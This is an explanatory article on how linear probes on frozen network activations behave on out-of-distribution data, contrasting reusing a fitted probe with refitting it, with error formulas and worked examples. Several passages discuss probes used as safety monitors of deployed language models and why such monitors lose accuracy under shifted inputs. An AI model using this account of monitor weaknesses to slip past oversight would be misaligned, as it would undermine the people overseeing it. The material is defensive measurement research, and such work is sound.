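# Testing linear probes on out-of-distribution inputs: reusing a fitted direction versus refitting it

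## Linear probes and the two ways of testing them on new data

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor fitted to the internal activations of a frozen neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's layers carry, and developers have begun to use them as monitors that need little compute on deployed language models. In both roles, people eventually apply a probe to inputs unlike those it was fitted on. They can keep the existing probe or fit a new one to the new inputs. The two procedures give different errors, for reasons that can be calculated, but published work calls either result "out-of-distribution performance".

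### Activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector h, often with hundreds or thousands of entries. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), so anyone who probes it must choose a layer and a rule for combining the tokens' vectors, such as averaging them or keeping only the last.

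The probe consists of a direction w, which is a vector of the same length as h, and an intercept b. Its score for an input is w·h + b. For a yes-or-no question, a positive score means yes and a negative score means no. Three ways of choosing w and b recur in this literature:

- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and picks the w and b that minimise cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.
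- The difference of class means needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples (μ₁) and of the negative ones (μ₀) and sets w = μ₁ − μ₀. A natural intercept places the boundary halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced this as "mass-mean probing" and found that it identified the direction separating true from false statements better than other linear techniques did.
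- Ridge regression handles continuous quantities, such as the position of an object in a picture. It minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small when the activations have many dimensions and the examples are few.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds the linear support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

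Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the probe its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to every layer of an image network and trained these probes without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, so the lower error means that a linear classifier can extract the answer more easily. A probe therefore measures how linearly readable the answer is. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between information and ease of use with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but someone who has to act quickly can use only the photograph.

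Alain and Bengio also pointed out that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, which made probes a general test for whether a layer holds information about some chosen factor. That is the first of the two uses, and it has a known weakness. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear readout can also accurately recover almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. When they probed the vision model DINOv3 for the positions of figures in drawn scenes, the average correlation between predicted and true position was 0.91, and it was still 0.51 for a copy with random, untrained weights. A good score therefore shows that the information is available to a linear readout, but it reveals much less about how the network organises that information.

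The other use is monitoring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model produces the activations anyway. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Because the probes were too weak to use alone, McKenzie and colleagues proposed them as a first filter. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. In the work behind that deployment, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues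 (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones.

Monitors normally have to handle new kinds of input. Labelled examples are scarcest for the behaviour that developers most want to catch, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the standard recipe as having another language model write the conversations used to fit the monitor. A monitor fitted this way faces unfamiliar data as soon as it is deployed.

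### Three procedures and their errors

The source distribution, S, is the kind of input that supplies the fitting data, and the target distribution, T, is the different kind of input on which the researcher then tests the probe. Inputs drawn from S are "in-distribution", and inputs outside S are "out-of-distribution". The error e(A→B) is that of a probe fitted on data from A and tested on examples from B that were not used for fitting.

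Reuse protocol:

1. Fit w and b on labelled source activations.
2. Test the probe on held-out source examples. This gives e(S→S).
3. Apply the same w and b, unchanged, to target examples. This gives e(S→T).

Refit protocol:

1. Divide the labelled target examples into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Fit a new w and b on the fitting part.
3. Test the new probe on the test part. This gives e(T→T).

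Joint fitting:

1. Pool labelled examples from source and target.
2. Fit a single w and b on the pool.
3. Test that probe on held-out examples from each distribution, and keep the two errors apart.

The refit error measures whether any linear probe can read the information in the target distribution. The reuse error measures whether the probe fitted on the source still works there. Joint fitting tests whether a single direction works for both distributions, even though fitting on the source alone did not find it. A low reuse error also shows that the information is linearly readable in the target, since the reused probe is itself linear, but a low refit error does not show that the source probe still works.

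Refitting needs enough labelled target data to fit a probe, whereas reuse needs target labels only to score one. With few labels, a refitted probe can be poor, and e(T→T) then overstates how hard the target is. McKenzie and colleagues saw this problem when they compared probes trained only on deployment examples with probes trained first on synthetic data and then on the same deployment examples, which is similar to joint fitting but done in sequence. Starting with synthetic data helped greatly when there were few deployment examples, and it still helped a little when there were 256.

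Checkervarty's experiments compared reused probes with refitted ones. One of his monitors had to detect whether an assistant's reply followed the user's instruction. He fitted probes to Gemma-3-27B-IT on up to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them, unchanged, on six evaluation sets. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the model writing the conversations was given only the definition of the concept and one example, the reused probes averaged 0.71. The same kind of probe, refitted by cross-validation on the evaluation sets themselves, reached 0.98. With 1 − AUROC as the error, e(S→T) is 0.29 and e(T→T) is 0.02. The transfer gap, which is the reused probe's error on the target minus the refitted probe's error on the same target, is therefore 0.27. Since the refitted probes showed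 that Gemma's activations contained nearly everything the monitor needed, Checkervarty attributed the reused probes' poor performance to the synthetic data.

Ridge probes show the same pattern. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two visual styles with identical layouts. The correlation of 0.91 came from fitting and testing a probe within one style, while a probe fitted on one style and tested on the other gave 0.65. They had centred the activations separately in each style, which adapts part of the readout to the target and is therefore a partial refit, even if a paper doesn't describe it as one.

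### The same test in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used the reuse protocol on recordings from animals, where the probe is a linear decoder of neurons' firing rates. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys during a task with eight types of trial, four in each of two contexts. The context determined the correct response to each image and which responses earned a reward, and it switched without warning. To find out how a brain area encoded context, the researchers fitted a decoder on some trial types and tested it on the others. They averaged its performance over the possible choices of fitting and testing conditions, called this measure cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), and credited similar techniques to studies from 2013 onwards.

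Ordinary decoding is joint fitting in the terms above, because it fits on some trials of every type and tests on held-out trials of the same types. Just after an image appeared, ordinary decoding of context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reached about 0.9, while CCGP stayed at chance. A linear decoder could extract the context when it had examples of every trial type, but a direction learned from only some types did not generalize to the rest.

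Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain how both results can hold at once. The neural responses to four stimuli, a triangle and a circle each in red and in blue, can be plotted as four points. If the points form a square, the direction from circle to triangle is the same for both colours, and a shape decoder fitted on the red stimuli also classifies the blue ones correctly. If the points lie at random positions in a space of many neurons, a decoder fitted on all four can still separate triangles from circles, but the direction fitted on red alone is unrelated to the direction from blue circle to blue triangle. In recordings from two monkeys that performed a task equally well, the task rule was decodable in both late in the cue presentation, but a rule decoder carried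 over to new conditions in only one.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) apply the red-and-blue test to artificial networks, using a difference-of-means probe for shape. They equate the probe's error on this test with what neuroscientists measure as CCGP.

### New to the probe or new to the network

Any probing result depends on two datasets, one used to train the network and another, usually much smaller, used later to fit the probe. The term "out-of-distribution" can mean that an input is unlike the first dataset, the second, or both.

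McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on inputs that differed from its fitting data. They fitted it on messages written by GPT-4o, and their test data included real dialogues and medical notes. The design did not depend on whether Llama-3.3-70B had seen similar text in its own training. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead used classes that were new to the network but not to the probe. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and froze them. They then fitted a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, and tested it on held-out CIFAR-100 pictures.

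A probe can also be tested by keeping the inputs fixed and changing the network. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the prompt set used to fit the probes changed by at most 0.027 in either direction. On a second prompt set not used for fitting, where both the inputs and the network had changed, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. These results suggest that a monitor can remain useful after a model upgrade, at least in these model families. They are weak evidence about how a probe handles new inputs, because running familiar prompts through a successor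 network is a different test from running unfamiliar prompts through the original one.

### One phrase for both protocols

Chou and colleagues use "OOD performance" for the test accuracy of the new CIFAR-100 classifier, which is e(T→T) expressed as an accuracy. They had to refit the readout because one built for ten classes has no outputs for a hundred others, and refitting is established practice in research on transfer between image datasets. Later in the paper, they also use the phrase for a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness or coarser pixels. The classes are unchanged, so the network's own final layer classifies these images without refitting, which corresponds to e(S→T).

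The two experiments also differed in which measurements on familiar data best predicted performance on unfamiliar data, the question the paper set out to study. For the refitted classifiers, geometric properties of the activations were strong predictors and accuracy on familiar data was a weak one. For the reused readout on corrupted pictures, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor. The experiments used different kinds of shift as well as different protocols, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the protocol alone. Still, a reader who treated "OOD performance" as a single quantity would wrongly expect the best predictor in one case to be the best in the other.

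Work on language-model monitors mostly uses "out-of-distribution" for tests that reuse a fitted direction. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct, and its out-of-distribution datasets are the ones not used to fit the probe.

| Work | Data behind the fit | Test data | New to the readout? | New to the network? | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
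| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic messages | External datasets | Yes | Not at issue | Reuse |
| *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* | All datasets but one | The dataset left out | Yes | Not at issue | Reuse |
| Chou and colleagues, new classes | CIFAR-100 | Held-out CIFAR-100 | No | Yes | Refit |
| Chou and colleagues, corrupted pictures | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | Reuse |

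The two protocols are easy to confuse, as a result from Chou and colleagues shows. They compared two published sets of weights for RegNet, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection. In one version of the architecture, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88%, while "OOD accuracy" on a collection of aircraft pictures fell from 42.75% to 25.86%. Both aircraft figures come from classifiers fitted on aircraft pictures, so the drop means that the newer weights leave aircraft types harder for any linear readout to tell apart. It could easily be mistaken for a classifier failing on unfamiliar data.

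## Why the two protocols give different errors

A reused probe usually makes more errors on the target than on its source. Some of the increase can come from the probe, which may no longer suit the data, and some from the data, which may be harder for any linear probe. Adding and subtracting e(T→T) separates the two parts:

e(S→T) − e(S→S) = [e(S→T) − e(T→T)] + [e(T→T) − e(S→S)]

The first bracket is the transfer gap, and the second is the change in difficulty from source to target, measured by how well a freshly fitted probe does on each. Comparing a refit score with the source score gives only the second bracket, while comparing a reuse score with the same source score gives the left-hand side, which combines both.

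Suppose a probe has 5% error on its source and 20% on the target. If a probe refitted on the target also has 20% error there, the target is harder than the source, and reusing the original probe adds no error. If the refitted probe has 5% error, the whole 15-point increase is transfer gap. If it has 2% error, the target is easier than the source, and the transfer gap is 18 points, which is larger than the 15-point difference between the original probe's source and target errors.

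Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, used nearly the same subtraction for classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another. Their "transfer loss" is e(S→T) minus the error of a fixed baseline, a linear support vector machine fitted on the target's raw word features. The transfer gap instead subtracts the error of a probe refitted on the same activations, so it isolates the error added by reuse, whereas the transfer loss also falls when a method finds better features. Because their 22 product types differed in difficulty, Glorot and colleagues found a plain difference unsatisfactory and added the ratio of the two errors. A gap of two percentage points doubles an error of 2% but raises an error of 20% by only a tenth.

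In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, the first bracket appears to account for most of the loss. Probes for the correctness of a model's answers still performed well when the researchers fitted and tested them on each dataset separately. But when the researchers fitted a two-dimensional projection of the activations on one task and applied it to another, correct and incorrect answers were mostly no longer separated, especially for datasets with long answers. The activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed.

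### Two classes with Gaussian noise

The size of the transfer gap depends on how the classes are arranged in activation space. Yang and colleagues derive a closed formula for the simplest case, a difference-of-means probe, such as a shape classifier fitted on red figures and tested on blue ones. Let u_S be the vector from the negative to the positive class mean in the source, and u_T the corresponding vector in the target.

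1. Scale the source direction to length one: ŵ = u_S/‖u_S‖.
2. Subtract from every target activation the midpoint between the two target class means. The class means now lie at +u_T/2 and −u_T/2.
3. Project the target activations onto ŵ. If d is the length of u_T and a is the cosine of the angle between u_S and u_T, then ŵ·u_T = da, and the class means land at +da/2 and −da/2.
4. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the scores are Gaussian, a positive example falls below zero with probability Φ(−da/2s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A negative example lands above zero with the same probability.

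The reused probe's error is therefore

e(S→T) ≈ Φ(−(d/2s)·a)

A refitted difference-of-means probe points along u_T, so its cosine with the target direction is 1. If the noise is equal in all directions, s stays the same and the refitted probe's error is Φ(−d/2s) whatever the angle. With d/2s = 2, the formula gives these errors:

| Cosine a | Angle | Refitted probe | Reused probe | Transfer gap |
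|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 0 | 90° | 2.3% | 50% | 47.7 points |
| −0.5 | 120° | 2.3% | 84.1% | 81.9 points |

At a right angle, the two target classes have the same average score, so the probe performs at chance. At larger angles, it does worse than chance because it keeps the sign it learned on the source. Reversing its answers at 120 degrees would reduce the error to 15.9%, but knowing to reverse them requires target labels.

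Small rotations raise the error only a little, because the cosine changes slowly near zero degrees. In the example above, the rotations of 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos found between base models and their successors would raise the error from 2.3% to between 2.8% and 5.1%. This helps explain why his probes still worked after the change of network.

Moving the class means closer together can also raise the error to 15.9%. Suppose that d/2s is 2 in the source, and that the target direction is the same as the source direction but the target class means are only half as far apart. Then d/2s is 1 in the target, and both the reused and the refitted probe have an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. This is 13.6 points higher than in the source, the same increase as with a rotation of 60 degrees. The increase is entirely due to difficulty here, whereas with the rotation it was entirely transfer gap. Because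 the reused probe has the same error in both cases, a refit is needed to tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues also explain the angle by splitting the shape direction into a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses when the colour changes. If these parts are at right angles and have squared lengths p and q, then a = (p − q)/(p + q). The red and blue directions are parallel when q is zero, 60 degrees apart when q is a third of p, and perpendicular when p and q are equal. A concept can therefore be perfectly readable in each colour even when a large part of its direction depends on colour.

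In a deep network that they trained on synthetic data, the formula closely matched the measured error of a shape probe fitted on red inputs and reused on blue ones. They then tried to raise the cosine in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, using 18 bilingual concepts with 80 word pairs each. They replaced the nonlinear function in the block just before the probed activations with one that passes its input through unchanged. The cosine rose for all 18 concepts, and transfer accuracy improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the intervention could also have changed the class distance and the noise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the angle.

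### A shifted midpoint

In the second step of the derivation, Yang and colleagues subtract the midpoint of the two target class means, and computing those means requires labelled target data. Strict reuse takes both the direction and the intercept from the source, so the threshold need not fall halfway between the target classes. For example, if a new prompt format shifts every activation by the same vector, the component of that vector along the probe's direction adds a constant to every score.

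Call this constant m, measured with the probe's direction scaled to length one. For classes of equal size, the error becomes

½Φ(−(da/2 + m)/s) + ½Φ(−(da/2 − m)/s)

A perfectly aligned probe (a = 1) with d/2s = 2 has an overall error of 25% when the offset is two noise units (m = 2s). The positive scores average four noise units above the threshold and almost never fall below it, but the negative scores average exactly at the threshold, so the probe gets half of them wrong. A refitted probe would have an error of 2.3%. With an offset of one noise unit, the reused probe's error would be 8%.

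AUROC is the same with and without the offset. It depends on the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example, and a constant added to both cancels. That difference has mean da and standard deviation √2·s, which leads to the formula that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, take from signal detection theory:

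AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), with SNR = da/s

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio along the probe, is 4 in the example, so AUROC is about 0.998 even though a quarter of the classifications are wrong. Whether a paper reports the offset as a failure therefore depends on whether it measures AUROC or accuracy.

The formula requires scores to be Gaussian within each class, which is a weaker condition than Gaussian activations. Ying and colleagues examined probe scores from three language models and found that most were close to Gaussian, with skewness within ±0.5 in 73% of cases. The relationship they were studying, between AUROC and a measure of similarity between probes, also held when they simulated clearly non-Gaussian scores.

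A new threshold can correct a pure offset but not a rotated direction. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tests a somewhat broader correction on readouts of a model's commitment to an answer before the answer appears in its text. When the researchers left one prompt format out of the fitting data and tested on it, the correlation between the readout and its target fell to about 0.38 to 0.44. Changing only the words that expressed the answers did less harm. Aligning the activations' means and scales across conditions did not restore transfer and sometimes made the correlations negative, so the prompt shift must have involved more than a simple mismatch in those statistics. An alignment fitted with labels might have recovered more.

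### Noise that differs by direction

The Gaussian table is based on equal noise in all directions, but noise in real activations is far from equal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), an analysis of how truth probes transfer between kinds of statement, reports activations with 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. The activations hardly varied along most directions, and a probe's weight on a direction with little variation in the test data can't change its answers much.

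The ordinary cosine between two probes counts every dimension equally, so it can understate or overstate how similarly they score target inputs. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32, but the two probes give almost identical scores if the first feature has variance 1 in the target and the second has variance 0.0001. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.32 if the second feature's variance is instead 900.

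Ying and colleagues recommend a covariance-weighted cosine, called the Mahalanobis cosine. For probes u and v and target covariance Σ, it is uᵀΣv divided by √(uᵀΣu)·√(vᵀΣv), which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on target data. In the earlier *Truthfulness Spectrum* study, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine between a reused and a refitted probe predicted the reused probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues extended the test to 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The R² stayed above 0.93 in every combination of model, layer and domain, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

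This is strong evidence that transfer depends on how closely the reused and refitted probes agree in the directions where the target data varies. It is less useful for forecasting transfer, because the calculation needs a probe refitted on labelled target data, and those labels are enough to score the reused probe directly.

Unequal noise also affects the refitted probe. When δ is the difference between the target class means and Σ_w is the covariance within the classes, the direction with the highest signal-to-noise ratio is Σ_w⁻¹δ, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It coincides with the difference of means when the noise is equal in all directions, but usually not otherwise. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in each of two features, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 3 in the second:

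- A refitted difference-of-means probe weights both features equally and has an error of 26.4%.
- A source probe that reads only the first feature is 45 degrees away from the target's difference of means, yet its error is 15.9%.
- Fisher's direction, which gives the noisy feature a ninth of the weight of the other, has an error of 14.6%.

The transfer gap is −10.5 points measured against the first refit and +1.3 measured against the last. The first gap is negative because the refitting method failed to find the best probe for the target data, so it does not show that the source data were better. Ying and colleagues met the same limitation when they used difference-of-means probes as the refitted reference, and the R² of their linear fit dropped from 0.98 to 0.79.

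### Regression and the directions the source leaves open

For probes that predict a continuous quantity, the cost of reuse has an exact formula that needs no Gaussian assumption. Let w_T and b_T be the weights and intercept of the best least-squares fit on the target, and let r = y − w_T·h − b_T be what remains unexplained. The source probe has weights w_T + Δw and intercept b_T + Δb, so its prediction error on a target example is

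r − (Δw·h + Δb)

The best fit leaves a remainder that has mean zero and no correlation with any feature, because otherwise another linear fit would have done better. When the error is squared and averaged over the target, the cross term therefore vanishes. Splitting the remaining square into a variance and a squared mean gives

excess error = Δwᵀ·Cov_T·Δw + (Δw·μ_T + Δb)²

where Cov_T is the covariance of the target activations and μ_T is their mean. The first term is the cost of having the wrong weights, and the second is the regression counterpart of the shifted midpoint. For squared error, the sum is the transfer gap, provided that the refitted probe has enough data to reach the best fit.

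A small example shows how large the first term can become. A probe predicts y = x₁ from activations with two uncorrelated features, x₁ and x₂, both with mean zero. The variance of x₁ is 1 everywhere. The source probe has weights (1, 0.5) instead of the correct (1, 0), so its excess error is 0.25 times the variance of x₂.

| Data | Variance of x₂ | Excess error | R² of the source probe | R² of a refitted probe |
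|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 1 |
| Target | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| More extreme target | 9 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 1 |

R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of y. At zero, the probe does no better than always predicting the average of y, and below zero it does worse. The probe and the relationship between activations and y are the same in all three rows, and only the variance of one irrelevant feature changes.

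On the source data, the wrong weight on x₂ increases the mean squared error by only 0.25% of the variance of y, so correcting it would barely improve the fit. Label noise can easily produce an error that large in the weight. With 400 source examples and label noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.05 for the weight on x₁ but 0.5 for the weight on x₂, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the feature's spread. Testing on held-out source examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because x₂ hardly varies there either.

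Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, analyse this situation for models with more weights than examples, which is common for probes on large networks. They divide the source directions into a few high-variance "major" ones and many low-variance "minor" ones. Ridge regression can use the minor directions to fit noise in its labels, which adds little error on the source. They prove that it also adds little error on the target as long as the target's overall variance in the minor directions is similar to the source's or smaller.

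When the target data vary strongly in the minor directions of the source data, ridge regression can do much worse. In some cases its excess error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of source examples, so reducing it tenfold takes at least a hundred times as much data. In the same setting, the excess error of principal component regression, which fits only the major directions, shrinks at a rate of 1/n, provided that most of the true signal lies in those directions, since the method discards any signal in the minor ones.

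These results assume that the correct weights are the same in source and target. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) explicitly states the corresponding assumption that one set of weights minimises the error in both distributions. Under that assumption, an unregularised fit would find the right weights given enough source data, provided that the data vary at least slightly in every relevant direction. The transfer gap then comes from limited data or from the penalty on the weights. In the Gaussian example with rotated directions, the source probe already uses the exact class means, so more source examples would not change its error. The excess-error formula covers both situations, because Δw can come from an imprecise estimate or from a real difference between the best source and target probes.

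### When no single probe serves both distributions

If a source probe and a refitted target probe both have low errors, it's tempting to conclude that some linear probe would do well on both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed why this needs a separate assumption. Their bound applies to any classifier h from a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers on a layer's activations. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

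e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½D(S, T) + λ

where e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the errors of h on the source and the target. The divergence D is twice the largest difference between how often two classifiers from the class disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source. The joint error λ is the smallest value that e_S + e_T can take for any single classifier in the class, and the classifier that achieves it is h*.

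The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
2. The two disagree on the target at most ½D more often than they do on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

Adding these up gives e_S(h) + ½D, plus the source and target errors of h*, which together are λ.

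The bound is often useless for predicting a probe's numerical error. If a linear classifier can tell source activations from target activations perfectly, ½D equals 1 and the bound allows any error. A large divergence also doesn't mean that transfer will fail. Glorot and colleagues trained a neural network on unlabelled reviews and used its features in place of raw words. Source and target reviews became easier to tell apart, but classifiers transferred better and beat all the compared methods in 11 of 12 pairs of product types.

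The joint error λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single probe can achieve, is more informative than the errors of two separately fitted probes. Separate probes can have different weights, so both errors can be zero even when λ is large. Consider activations with two coordinates, x and z, where z is 0 for source inputs and 1 for target inputs. In the source, positive examples have x = 1 and negative ones have x = −1. In the target, the signs are reversed. A probe that uses only x can be perfect on the source, and reversing its sign makes it perfect on the target. The best straight line classifies only three of the four groups correctly, so λ is 0.5. Since any single probe's two errors add up to at least λ, every linear probe that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least half the target, and the one that uses only x is wrong on all of it.

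The Gaussian example gives less extreme values. Suppose that the class means are equally far apart in both distributions, and that each distribution is centred on its own midpoint. A difference-of-means probe fitted on equal amounts of source and target data then points halfway between the directions fitted to each distribution separately. Its error on each distribution is 4.2% when those directions are 60 degrees apart, 7.9% at 90 degrees and 15.9% at 120 degrees, compared with 2.3% for separate probes. No single linear probe has a lower combined error, so λ is twice each of the joint probe's figures. The joint probe makes more errors on the source than the reused probe, but far fewer on the target, where the reused probe's errors at the same angles are 15.9%, 50% and 84.1%.

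A small λ does not guarantee that fitting on the source will find the probe that works for both distributions. In the regression example, the weights (1, 0) are perfect in both distributions but fit the source data only slightly better than (1, 0.5). *When Does a Language Model Commit?* describes a similar pattern in a language model, where readouts fitted on all conditions together succeeded but those fitted without one condition transferred poorly to it. The paper's interpretation is that related conditions encode the same information in different coordinates. But if the pooled readout also did well within each condition, one set of weights worked for all of them, and the conditions used to fit the other readouts were not varied enough to identify those weights.

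## Which parts of the probe stay fixed, and which metric is scored

The calculations above describe a probe by its direction and intercept. A working probe has more settings than these, and a researcher can take each of them from the source or from the target. Before the probe gives a verdict on any input, someone has to fit or choose:

- the layer that supplies the activations
- the token position, or the rule for pooling several tokens into one vector
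- the mean and scale that standardise the activations
- the strength of the regularisation penalty
- the direction and the intercept
- the threshold that turns a score into a yes or a no

Strict reuse takes every part of the probe from the source data. Several published transfer tests take one or two parts from the target data, so their results measure something between reuse and refitting.

### From strict reuse to a full refit

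With standardisation, the score for an input is w·((h − μ)/σ) + b, where μ and σ are each feature's mean and standard deviation and the division is elementwise. The probe predicts yes if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The mean contributes only the constant −w·(μ/σ), so replacing the source mean with the target mean shifts every score by the same amount, as changing b would. Each weight is divided by its own feature's standard deviation, so replacing σ changes the probe's direction in activation space.

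The table orders the possible adaptations roughly by how much they take from the target.

| Step | What changes | Target data needed to adapt | Can AUROC change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reuse | Nothing | None | No |
| New threshold | τ | Unlabelled examples to flag a chosen share of inputs, or labelled negatives to reach a chosen false-positive rate | No |
| New mean | μ | Unlabelled examples | No, unless each feature also gets a new scale |
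| New intercept and scale for the score | Two numbers | A few labelled examples of both classes | No, unless the sign flips |
| New layer | Which of several source-fitted probes to use | Enough labels to rank the candidates | Yes |
| New direction | w, and everything that depends on it | Enough labels to fit a whole probe | Yes |

Token position, pooling rule and penalty strength should be treated like the layer, because choosing any of them by its target score also uses target labels. Every row needs separate labelled target examples for the final test.

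Setting a threshold can take a lot of data, even though it is a single number. A threshold meant to flag 1% of negatives depends on the highest-scoring 1% of negatives in the calibration sample, which is one example out of 100 but 100 out of 10,000.

The usual way to get a new intercept and scale is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with the old score as its only input. It can break down when the old score perfectly separates the few labelled examples by class, because the best slope is then infinite and the fitted curve becomes a step. Ding and Zhang (2026) ran into this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* when they applied Platt scaling to a language model's yes-or-no outputs. The fit in effect shifted the threshold and did not improve calibration.

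### Means and signs from the test data

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a probe that needs no labels and whose threshold comes entirely from normalisation. The method turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and searches for a direction that gives them opposite truth values. The words "Yes" and "No" themselves separate the activations, so Burns and colleagues subtract the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and do the same for "No", separately for each prompt wording. They also normalise the scale, which they call inessential. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this step as dividing each set of activations by its standard deviation.

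The probe assigns a probability of truth to each text, p⁺ and p⁻, and answers yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. That happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. With centring alone, this means

w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the raw activations and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two means. The intercept cancels, and the means supply the whole threshold. Anyone who recomputes them on a new dataset is therefore setting a new threshold from unlabelled target data.

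In their transfer test, Burns and colleagues fitted the probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Fitting on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% for fitting and testing on the same dataset. They don't specify which dataset's means they used in this test. If they used the target dataset's, the result belongs in the "new mean" row of the table, and strict reuse could have been less accurate.

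The sign of the direction is another setting. Without labels, contrast-consistent search can't determine which side of the boundary means "yes", and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) treats this as a separate step. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies on each test set, although they outlined a way to find the sign without supervision. For a probe at chance on 400 test examples, taking the higher figure raises expected accuracy only from 50% to 52%. But it turns 20% into 80%, so a probe that reverses its answers on the target looks like a success. In a transfer test, the researcher can avoid this by fixing the sign on the source.

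In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's own mean before plotting its activations. Their basic mass-mean probe has no intercept, so its boundary passes through whichever mean was subtracted. Strictly reusing this probe therefore requires subtracting the source mean from the target activations. They also define a version for test examples drawn from the same distribution as the fitting data, which corrects the direction using the data's covariance. Using the corrected version on the source and the basic version on the target would compare two different probes.

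Centring on the target mean works well when both classes are equally common in the target data, as in the datasets that Burns and colleagues balanced. It can fail badly for a monitor looking for something rare. In the earlier Gaussian example, the class means are four noise units apart. If only 10% of target examples are positive, the overall mean is 0.4 noise units above the negative mean. A probe fitted on balanced source data and recentred on this overall mean would flag 34% of negatives instead of 2.3%. With 1% positives, it would flag 48% of negatives.

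### Choosing the layer by its target score

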